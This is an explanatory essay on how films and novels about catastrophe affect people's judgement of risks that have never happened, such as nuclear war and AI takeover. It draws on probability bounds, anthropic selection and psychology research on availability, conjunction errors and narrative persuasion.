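# How fiction about catastrophe shapes the perception of risks that have no precedent

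## Judging a danger that has never happened

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm that has never been recorded, or never at the relevant scale. Examples include full-scale nuclear war, an abrupt collapse of the climate and a loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence. People still hold opinions about such dangers, and governments decide whether to spend money on them. Much of what people picture when they think about these dangers comes from films and novels. Psychologists, media researchers and philosophers have asked whether those stories distort people's judgement of such risks or make that judgement possible. The question arises because people can't judge these risks in the ordinary way, from comparable past cases.

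The usual way to estimate a risk is to count how often the event has happened in similar cases. An insurer who wants to know how likely a house is to burn down looks at many similar houses and counts how many burned last year. The share that burned is called a base rate. A base rate is reliable only if the past cases resemble the one being judged and include enough events. If the event has never happened, the base rate is zero, and hardly anyone would take zero as the true probability of nuclear war.

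### What a count of zero allows

Medical researchers meet the same problem in drug trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool such trials, points out that a trial with no case of a side effect does not show that the drug cannot cause it. A reader also has to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Statisticians can still use the "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit on the rate. If a side effect has probability p for each of n patients, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 1,500 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no cases would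 be less than 5%.

The same arithmetic works for years. August 2026 was the eighty-first anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, which Global Issues' *Hiroshima fosters hope, 81 years on from nuclear catastrophe* (2026) reported from the memorial ceremony, and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki remain the only uses of nuclear weapons in war, as Euronews' Arabic service (2025) noted a year earlier. Eighty-one years without another gives an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7% a year. An exchange, with both sides firing, only became possible when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Counting from then leaves 77 years and a bound of 3.9%. (The thing to count is a nuclear exchange, not any war between nuclear powers, since India and Pakistan have fought each other with the bomb on both sides.)

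The lower bound is zero. The following figures come from the formula, assuming that the chance is the same every year and that the years are independent.

| Chance of an exchange in any one year | Chance of 81 clear years | Chance of at least one exchange in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |

The historical record provides little evidence against either the top row or the third, even though they describe very different worlds. It provides some evidence against the bottom row, but not enough to rule it out.

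Readers can easily mistake the bound for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. Someone who wants a single figure can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imagined occurrence and one imagined non-occurrence to the data and gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The 1 in the numerator is the imagined occurrence, so the estimate depends much more on that assumption than on history.

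The assumption that the danger is the same every year is also doubtful. The number of states with nuclear weapons has grown from one in 1945 to nine today, and the danger was unusually high in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over missiles in Cuba. If the danger varies, the bound applies to its average over the whole period, and next year's danger may be much higher or lower.

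### Three kinds of missing precedent

Neither a nuclear exchange nor a takeover by AI systems has ever occurred. For a takeover, it is not even clear how many years without one should be counted, because years in which nobody had built a system capable of it are no evidence of safety. For nuclear war, analysts can at least estimate the immediate physical damage, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that these estimates rest on nuclear physics, past experience and test data. Analysts know much less about how likely anyone is to fire a nuclear weapon.

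Large asteroids have hit the Earth, but long before anyone could record it. The Chicxulub crater in Mexico dates from about 65 million years ago. Scientists can roughly estimate how often such impacts happen from craters like this one and from telescope surveys of objects near the Earth. Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law and public policy at Duke University, compared these impacts with a "strangelet" accident in a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*. In such an accident, a particle collider would set off a reaction that shrinks the Earth to a small lump of exotic matter. Scientists can study the evidence left by past impacts and climate shifts, but they have no such evidence for a strangelet accident.

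Pandemics have occurred many times, but never at a scale that threatened the species. The influenza of 1918 killed 20 to 40 million people, and Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, still does not count it as a true catastrophe. The worst case on record should not be treated as an upper limit. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) explain in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophic losses tend to have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme outliers can far exceed everything that came before. Past records are a good guide to how tall the tallest person of the next century will be, but a poor guide to how deadly the worst future epidemic will be.

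A story about a danger is harder to check when the danger has never happened. A viewer who doubts a film about an asteroid strike can look up astronomers' estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth, but no such figure exists for AI takeovers.

### Why survivors do not find their own extinction

Some events would be missing from the record even if they were common. An extinct species cannot examine its past, so every observer looks back on a history in which its own species survived, whether its planet is safe or dangerous. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculate how much this distorts estimates of natural existential risks, which are natural events that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects.

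In their simplest example, a catastrophe has an even chance of striking in a given period, and humanity would survive it one time in ten. Out of a thousand planets in this position, 500 would escape the catastrophe and 500 would suffer it, with survivors on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the past, and only 50 of them, about 9%, have the catastrophe in their records. Survivors who trusted the records would put the chance at 9% when it had been 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero.

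Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, make the same objection to taking comfort from the nearly four billion years that life on Earth has lasted. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived, however rare such planets are. They therefore use the date of Earth's formation, which this selection effect does not bias. If cosmic disasters often sterilized planets, nearly all civilizations would have to appear early in the history of the universe, yet Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

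The survival record may be stronger evidence than this criticism suggests. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed and in effect apply the rule of three at other confidence levels. They find that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They then test whether observer selection undermines this result. If extinction rates had been very high, most of the few lineages that survived long enough to do science would have got there fast, and so would have a short past. In the simplest model, correcting for observer selection changes the bound by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes severe only if developing science takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they find implausible.

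Their argument is persuasive for asteroids and supervolcanoes. But as they and Tegmark and Bostrom all state, it does not extend to human-made dangers, because the ancestors whose long survival it relies on never faced a nuclear arsenal. The selection effect is only partial for nuclear war. A nuclear war that left most people alive would be in the historical record, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence that such wars are not frequent, but it is much weaker evidence against a war that nobody would survive.

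### What people use instead

When an event has never happened, analogy can substitute for a known frequency, and sometimes it works very well. When people feared that heavy-ion collisions at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a strangelet, a technical report argued that cosmic rays cause equivalent collisions in nature, and that any such disaster would start naturally at least a thousand times as often as in an accelerator. Tegmark and Bostrom combine that ratio with their own upper bound on how often such disasters occur naturally to get a yearly risk of at most one in a trillion. The analogy holds because the natural and artificial collisions are physically the same. Comparisons of AI with earlier inventions, or with the arrival of a more intelligent species, are much looser, and people who make them tend to disagree about which features matter.

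Models are more useful for estimating a catastrophe's consequences than its likelihood, as the nuclear case shows. Expert judgement can address more questions but sometimes rests on little evidence. Posner, who tried to weigh the costs and benefits of preventing several catastrophes, called one of his inputs a "wild guess" and declined to give any probability for abrupt climate change.

Nuclear near misses, such as false alarms and crises that ended without a launch, give researchers a few cases to study where there would otherwise be none. Bennett, in a chapter on historical case studies for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, compares the number of nuclear uses and close calls with the number of space shuttle flights and crashes, and concludes that standard frequency statistics have sharp limits. Case studies can partly make up for these limits, though Bennett does not claim that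 they fully solve the problem. Researchers must also judge how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that.

Stories can also influence formal analysis. The National Academies advise analysts of nuclear risk to include every class of scenario they can envision, since leaving some out makes the total too low. What analysts can envision presumably depends in part on what they have read and watched. For AI, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifesto-like texts in *The Stories We Govern By*: one from a group that expects extinction, one from an investor who wants faster development, and one from researchers concerned with present harms. They argue that each camp treats the technology's path as more or less settled, and that this narrows the range of policies that seem open. They closely read only one text per camp and did not measure any effect on governments.

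Fiction here means an account of particular events that an author has invented. It includes films, television dramas, novels and written scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of one possible future. A scenario is fiction even when its author offers it as a forecast and gets the science right. The label means only that somebody chose the events, not that the scenario is mistaken. This is why critics warn against "generalization from fictional evidence", the habit of drawing conclusions about the world from events an author chose. A manifesto is not fiction, because it argues about the future without narrating it. A history of the Cuban missile crisis and a numerical climate model are not fiction either, although a screenwriter may borrow from both.

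### The case that people worry too little

Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, gives reason to worry that people fear rare global catastrophes too little, whereas critics of disaster fiction usually complain that it makes people too afraid. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders or fishing fleets each take more than their share and together ruin the pasture or the stock. Societies can often overcome that problem because they learn from experience to act together, but rare global catastrophes give them no chance to learn this way.

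Wiener traces the neglect of these dangers to psychology and politics. People judge probability partly by how easily examples come to mind, which is known as the availability heuristic. No examples come to mind for an event that nobody has lived through, and Wiener calls this the "unavailability heuristic". Mass numbing makes the neglect worse. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so the prospect of a billion deaths does not move them a thousand times as much as the prospect of a million. The last cause is underdeterrence, because lawsuits, fines and lost elections restrain the people who create a risk only if someone survives to impose them.

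The public is often more worried than experts about dangers people have experienced, but Wiener finds that experts are more worried than the public about "uncommons" risks, which people have not experienced. The best argument for early precaution against such risks is that society cannot learn from experience, not scientific uncertainty itself. When a harm arrives gradually, a society can tolerate a lot of uncertainty because it can observe the effects and adjust.

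Some evidence points the other way, including some that Wiener had set out in the 2005 review. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other researchers found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare and dreaded ones. This may be compatible with the neglect of unprecedented dangers if most dreaded risks have a vivid precedent, such as a plane crash or a reactor accident. If so, a sufficiently vivid film might take the place of the missing precedent and lead people to exaggerate a danger they had neglected.

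Whether it helps for fiction to make a catastrophe easier to imagine depends on how worried the public already is. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* describes how optimism, a lack of available examples and a dislike of unpleasant thoughts can together make people complacent, and suggests that making examples more available can then be the remedy. On this view, a good film about nuclear war does a public service. Wiener's review, by contrast, remarks that Hollywood's asteroids and other disasters make the real dangers seem silly to the public, though it offers no audience data for this.

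The review also describes a problem that would remain even if every film were realistic. The lower the probability people are willing to consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine, without limit. Precautions against one catastrophe may also cause another, as when an attempt to deflect an asteroid makes the collision worse. Someone has to decide which dangers deserve funding, and films offer little guidance because screenwriters choose disasters to suit a plot.

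## How imagining an event makes it seem more probable

The availability heuristic, which Wiener uses to explain why people neglect rare catastrophes, comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973). The paper begins with the fact that people recall examples of common things faster than examples of rare things, and usually find likely events easier to imagine than unlikely ones. Ease is therefore a fair clue to frequency, but it misleads people when something else, such as a film, has made an event easy to recall or picture.

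Tversky and Kahneman first checked whether people can sense how easily things will come to mind. Students looked at a grid of nine letters and had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from it in two minutes. Across sixteen grids, the guesses correlated at 0.96 with the number of words that students produced. The researchers then asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because words that start with K come to mind more easily than words like "make". This second result is weaker than it looks because Tversky and Kahneman picked the five letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place. Someone who vaguely knew that consonants tend to come first would have got all five wrong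 without searching memory for examples.

Nobody can look up the probability of a unique event. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when history seems irrelevant, people try to construct a scenario that leads from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable one, the event seems impossible or very unlikely. If they think of several, or of a single compelling one, it seems probable. A compelling scenario may also make it harder to think of others, particularly those that end differently.

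As one illustration, they wrote that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more probable after watching a film that vividly portrayed one. This example appealed to readers' own experience, while the paper's ten studies all dealt with frequencies, or with probabilities that reduce to frequencies.

### Running a story forward in the mind

Working out how a war might start is a different mental task from remembering a car crash. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) compares it to running a computer model. To judge whether the United States will send troops to secure the Saudi oilfields, for example, a person looks for a way the present situation could lead to that outcome. The easier it is to find one, the more probable the outcome seems.

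This kind of imagining follows rules other than those of probability. Students read about a Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction, and they completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have done. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and 33 students put him back on his normal route. In the other, he took his normal route but left work early, and only 8 students changed the route. No student in either group wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, although the meeting of the two vehicles at that moment was the least likely part of the story. People mostly undid the accident by removing something unusual, which Kahneman and Tversky call a "downhill" change. They call adding something unusual an "uphill" change.

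A good scenario, in these terms, runs mostly downhill. It is especially satisfying if the listener couldn't see at first how the present might lead to the ending and the intermediate events supply the connection. "The Simulation Heuristic" also reports an informal observation that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. Little research existed on the question, but the paper hypothesizes that people favour scenarios in which dramatic events mark the turning points, and underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that arrive through slow, incremental change. If so, a false alarm in a missile bunker will seem a likelier cause of war than the gradual decay of arms-control agreements, regardless of which is more dangerous.

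### Experiments on imagined outcomes

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to change predictions about it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier researchers had found that people who explain a hypothetical event come to expect it, and thought this happened because explaining the event creates causal connections. Carroll asked some students to explain the result as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

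The comparison was between two groups that had both imagined an outcome, so it shows a difference between them but not how much imagining changed each group's predictions. Carroll's second experiment also had mixed results. He asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a striking event, an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the more statistical prediction of the team's season record.

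In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ease of imagining an event affects how probable it seems. They invented a disease and told students that it was spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that most people have had, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy. Others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about the same symptoms. Those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it than those who only read about them, apparently because they took the difficulty of imagining the symptoms as a sign that the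 disease was improbable.

Many unprecedented risks are hard to picture, so asking a report's readers to imagine an abstract danger could make it seem less likely. A film supplies the images for its audience. If perceived likelihood depends on how easily people can imagine an event, a film should raise it most for dangers they could not have pictured unaided. Sherman and colleagues did not test this, since their students had to produce the images themselves.

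Imagining can also change what people do. Sherman and colleagues describe earlier work in which homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Imagining does not always make judgement worse. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a 2021 paper in which people's perception of pandemic risks improved when they combined factual information with imagined consequences. The researchers in that study had real infection figures to use alongside the imagined scene, but no such figures exist for a danger that has never occurred.

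### Why extra detail makes a forecast convincing

A story about the future comes true only if all of its several events happen. The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, because each happens whenever both do. Someone who judges the combination more probable than one of its parts commits the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, looked for this error in forecasts.

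In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students considered a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused a flood with the same death toll. The second event is only one of the ways in which the first could happen, but the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood and 2.2% for the flood. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that range from hundredths of a percent to 50%.)

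Three months later Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, giving an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. In a second pair of questions, adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption had a smaller effect, raising the average from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone who imagines such a fall in consumption thinks of higher prices anyway.

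Their explanation is that the added event supplies a cause. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland. They judge it fairly likely, and so raise their estimate of both events happening together. A question about heart attacks supports this account. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead described a second, unrelated man as over 55, so that age could no longer explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%.

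Adding a motive has the same effect as adding a cause. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. Among those given the statement that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Among those whose statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did, even though he could have killed the man for other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't the first thing that comes to mind, which are much the same qualities screenwriters look for in a motive.

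The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first Istanbul group can't have understood the question as asking about a diplomatic break *without* an invasion, because each group saw only one version and the first group's version did not mention Poland. But since nobody saw both questions, no forecaster contradicted himself. The second group learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group may have overlooked, and people can reasonably raise their estimates when they learn of a new route. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low, and the story corrected a failure of imagination. However, a forecaster persuaded by the Polish scenario should then give a higher figure for a break by any route than for a break with an invasion, and a story gives its audience no reason to make that further adjustment.

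Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable. If a film about accidental nuclear war has seven steps, and we assume for illustration that each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the full sequence has about a 21% chance.

| Step added to the story | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|
| A warning system reports missiles that do not exist | 80% |
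| The operators fail to find the fault in time | 64% |
| Commanders pass the warning to the president | 51% |
| The president believes it | 41% |
| The president orders a strike | 33% |
| The crews obey | 26% |
| The other side fires back | 21% |

Adding events to a story makes it less probable but more convincing, since each event now has a cause and a consequence. If plausibility depends mainly on the least likely step, as Kahneman and Tversky thought, a seven-step story should seem as plausible as a two-step one when the least likely step in each has an 80% chance of happening.

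The product is 48% if each step has a probability of 90%, but only 8% if each has a probability of 70%. Each estimate must also be conditional on the earlier steps. A warning that has already fooled the operators and their commanders is more likely than an average warning to fool the president. Anyone who multiplies estimates made for each step in isolation will usually get too low a probability for a story whose events cause one another.

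Rewording the question can prevent many conjunction errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in another version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students gave the combination a higher figure than the single event. When they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, 25% made this error. The share fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A hundred men are easy to imagine, but a forecaster who tries to imagine a hundred versions of the next decade, and asks how many include a nuclear war, has no real group to count and may think of versions taken from films.

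### Splitting an outcome into its parts

Someone who has seen several films about nuclear war can list several ways for one to start. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain why making such a list, which psychologists call unpacking, raises the judged probability of war. They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. For example, people judge "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" more probable than "death from natural causes", although both descriptions cover exactly the same deaths.

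In the theory, a person compares the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H with the evidence for its alternative A. If s stands for the strength of that evidence, or "support", the judged probability of H is

s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

A general description brings to mind only some of the evidence for the cases it covers, so its support is usually less than the total support for those cases when someone lists them separately. Listing cases can therefore change a judged probability without any new information. In an invented example, the support for a nuclear war in the next 50 years is 1 and the support for no war is 9, so the judged probability of war is 1/10, or 10%. If someone splits the war into a false alarm, a regional conflict that escalates and a deliberate attack, with supports of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the total support for war is 1.8 and its judged probability rises to 1.8/10.8,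 or 17%. If the person instead keeps war as a single item and lists several ways for peace to last, the support for peace might rise from 9 to 13, and the judged probability of war would fall to 1/14, or 7%.

Tversky and Koehler found the same effect when people had no reason to treat the question as a hint, as they might when an experimenter mentions heart disease. They asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's telephone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

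Unpacking can make people more hopeful as well as more afraid. Karmarkar (2022) cites research in which listing the ways a patient might survive raised the judged chance of survival. Disaster films usually unpack only the disaster and leave the uneventful future as one item. As a contrast, Karmarkar notes work by Sloman and colleagues (2004), who found that listing atypical examples can lower the judged probability of the whole category. A far-fetched film about a real danger could perhaps make that danger seem less likely, much as the obscure symptoms made the invented disease seem less likely.

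Imagining an event in detail can make it seem more probable even to experts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts from experts over some twenty years, tried scenario exercises on several groups of them and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Companies and governments use such exercises to make planners consider more possibilities. Tetlock's specialists judged the probabilities of rival futures for a country, such as whether Canada would hold together or Quebec would secede, and worked through more detailed scenarios for how each might come about. Only one of the futures could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to more than 1 because the experts found one future after another more believable without lowering their estimates for the others to match.

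The exercises did more harm to the experts who were otherwise better forecasters. Tetlock calls these people foxes, because they draw on many ideas, and contrasts them with hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that when events proved them wrong, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount required by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. The openness that helped foxes learn from real events also made them more easily swayed by imagined ones. The organizers of a later forecasting tournament took account of this problem in their scenario training, which taught people to think of more futures but also warned them not to give a set of rival outcomes a total probability above 1.

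### When many paths lead to the same disaster

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a frightening story gives the probability of that particular story. The disaster might also happen in another way, so a small product doesn't show that it is unlikely. The sequence in the seven-step film has a 21% chance of happening in full and a 79% chance of breaking somewhere. Suppose that if it breaks, there is still a 30% chance of a nuclear war that starts differently. The total probability of nuclear war is then 21% plus 30% of 79%, or about 45%, more than twice the figure for the film.

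Kahneman and Tversky expected people to overrate events for which one plausible scenario exists and to underrate events that could come about in many ways, each unlikely. Their example was the failure of a plan. Each possible cause may be negligible, but the chance that at least one occurs can be very high. With forty independent causes at 2% each, the plan fails 55% of the time (1 − 0.98^40). Someone who considers only one cause will see a 2% risk and feel reassured.

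A film can make people overestimate the danger it shows and underestimate the dangers it leaves out, so it could raise or lower their estimate of the total risk. How to correct that estimate depends on what would have to happen for the catastrophe to occur. If it requires a long series of particular events, any one break in the series prevents it, and people are likely to overestimate its probability. They are likely to underestimate the risk if safety requires every safeguard to work every time. People who disagree about nuclear war or advanced AI often disagree about which of these descriptions fits. Showing that a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* is improbable therefore does not settle how probable its ending is, because other events could lead to the same ending.

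One weakness of the many-paths reply is that listing forty ways for the world to end unpacks the disaster, and support theory predicts that this will raise the estimate whether or not the items justify the increase. The paths may also overlap. If all forty begin with a military crisis between the same two countries, and that crisis has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that any of them happens is at most 10%. A partial safeguard is to unpack survival in as much detail as disaster and make the two totals add up to 1. This removes the inconsistency that Tetlock found, but the estimates can still be wrong.

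### How well the findings have held up

The conjunction fallacy is one of the firmer results here. Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, and later critics have mostly disputed what the errors mean. Some argue that people take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "worth mentioning", in which case choosing the more detailed answer is sensible. They think that asking "how many out of 100" reduces errors because it removes this ambiguity. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the wording helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in numerical estimates and in choices between bets. They warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make them in ordinary life. The forecasting questions also can't be repeated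 exactly, because they were about 1983.

The evidence about ease is more qualified. In the usual experiment, people list a few or many examples of something and then make a judgement. People who recalled twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled twelve times they had been unassertive, apparently because twelve examples are hard to find. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled the many studies of this effect to test whether the feeling of ease produces it. They found a medium-sized effect on average, but also signs that the published studies exaggerate it, and the feeling of ease explained only part of it.

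Support theory implies that the probabilities people assign to a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 1. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them.

Several research groups have found that people consider an outcome more likely after imagining it, and later experiments suggest that imagining it repeatedly strengthens the effect. The effect may not be equally strong in everyone. According to the title of a second paper from the pandemic project, imagining a personalized scenario "selectively" raised older adults' perceived risk of viral transmission. In Carroll's and Sherman's experiments, researchers asked people to picture an outcome, whereas filmgoers watch for pleasure, know that a writer made the story up, and may not have to judge the danger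 until months later.

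## How invented stories become beliefs about the world

Filmgoers who know that a screenwriter invented a nuclear war may still let it influence their judgements of real wars. The writer usually invents only the characters and events, while many of the cities, weapons and institutions in the story are real. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) begins with Aristotle's view that a poet tells of the kind of events that could happen, not of events that have. Readers can learn a lot of true information from novels, but they have to separate the true from the false themselves, usually while reading for pleasure. Psychologists have several explanations for why they often fail.

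### Accepting first and doubting afterwards

The psychologist Richard Gerrig argued in 1993 that readers have no mental mechanism that keeps fictional information out of their beliefs about the real world. He drew on Daniel Gilbert's theory that people cannot understand a statement without at first accepting it. Rejecting the statement is a separate step that takes effort, and a reader who wants to know what happens next has little reason to stop and do it.

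Gerrig and Deborah Prentice tested the idea in 1991 with a story called "The Kidnapping", whose characters discuss real-world topics. Half of their claims about these topics are false, for example that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Readers later took longer to judge whether a statement was true if the characters had made a false claim about the same topic. The delay suggests that the false claim had become part of the knowledge readers were consulting. Earlier work had instead suggested that people store facts from a story separately from what they know about the world.

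In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis asked students how far they agreed with claims made in a story. Students accepted weak and even plainly false claims when the story was set at another university, but resisted them when it was set at their own. This difference suggested that people check a story once it touches on something they know, but it did not appear in three exact replications by other researchers. Students in those studies accepted the false claims even when the setting was familiar.

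### Absorption in a story

Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back slightly changed. Building on this comparison, Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a questionnaire to measure narrative transportation, which is absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling all focused on its events. They expected absorbed readers to argue back less, to experience the story almost as if it had happened to them, and to give weight to the views of characters they liked. The questionnaire has 15 items, with total scores from 15 to 105, and covers matters such as how easily the reader could picture the events and whether the reader's mind wandered.

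Three of the four experiments used a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In the first, 97 students read it, some believing that it came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. They then estimated how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States and how likely such a death is at an Ohio mall, with answers to the second question ranging from once every 50 years to once a week. Students with above-average absorption in the story thought stabbings more frequent, scoring 11.35 on an index that combined the two answers, compared with 10.26 for the rest.

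The label made no overall difference to how absorbed the students were or to what they believed. It made none in a third experiment either, in which some of the 274 students read that the story was a physician's dream. However, about a third of the students in these two experiments later got the label wrong or could not say what it was, and a label that readers have forgotten can hardly protect them. In their last experiment, Green and Brock therefore made students confirm the label before reading. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards, and fiction still had as much effect as fact. But among students in the second experiment who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the story was true held more story-like beliefs on two of the four measures. In the first experiment, the same comparison gave one difference in the opposite direction. Samples of this size could also miss a small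 effect of the label.

Comparing more and less absorbed readers doesn't show whether absorption changes beliefs, because people who already think violence is common may find a story about a murder more gripping. Green and Brock tested this possibility with 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. But more and less absorbed readers could still have differed in other ways, so the fourth experiment manipulated absorption directly.

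The new story was about a boy and his dog, stranded on the ice without food, who each resist the temptation to kill the other until a pilot rescues them. Some students read it normally. Others had to look for words too difficult for a child of nine or ten, which lowered their average absorption from 63.8 to 59.0. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's lessons about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86, the distracted readers 4.65, and people who had not read the story 4.50. Reading the story normally therefore raised agreement by only about a third of a point, and distraction removed more than half of that increase.

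This result is the paper's best evidence that absorption causes belief change, but it has two limitations. The readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock controlled for recall, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. The beliefs that differed were also about values such as loyalty, whereas the questions about stabbings came from experiments that measured absorption without manipulating it.

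Green and Brock also looked for signs that absorbed readers argue less with a story. In their second experiment, 69 students reread the murder story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half more than 10. Absorption may have reduced their doubts, but some students may have been less absorbed because they found the story implausible. The sample was too small to test whether the students' level of doubt explained what they came to believe. In a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) still include lower resistance to persuasion among the possible effects of absorption.

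### Keeping the claim and losing its source

A reader who doubts a claim in a story may still be misled by it months later, if they remember the claim but forget why they doubted it. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing claims about the world, some of them false, and then a general knowledge test. Across three experiments, reading a claim in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was true or false. Rereading the stories strengthened the effect. A week later, the effect was strongest for claims people had already been tested on in the first session, so giving a wrong answer once probably helped them remember it.

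The participants knew that they were using the stories to answer. But reading the stories also made them more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that people rarely give unless they have read the story. They seem to have attributed the information both to the story and to their own prior knowledge. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues more generally that confusion about sources cannot by itself explain how people process fiction.

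Warning readers about errors in fiction does not help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students relied on the stories just as much after being told that fiction contains errors. Simplifying the stories, which should have left students more attention for spotting mistakes, also made no difference. A third experiment reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. Readers even pick up errors that contradict well-known facts, as Eslick, Fazio and Marsh note in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (2011).

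All these errors were passing remarks, whereas in a disaster film the disaster is the plot. It is not obvious which should affect beliefs more. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives a reason to expect stories to teach fewer side facts than other texts do, because readers are busy following how the events connect and may not retain minor details. If so, experiments with trivia could understate what people take from the central event of a film. But the central event is also the part that viewers are most certain was invented.

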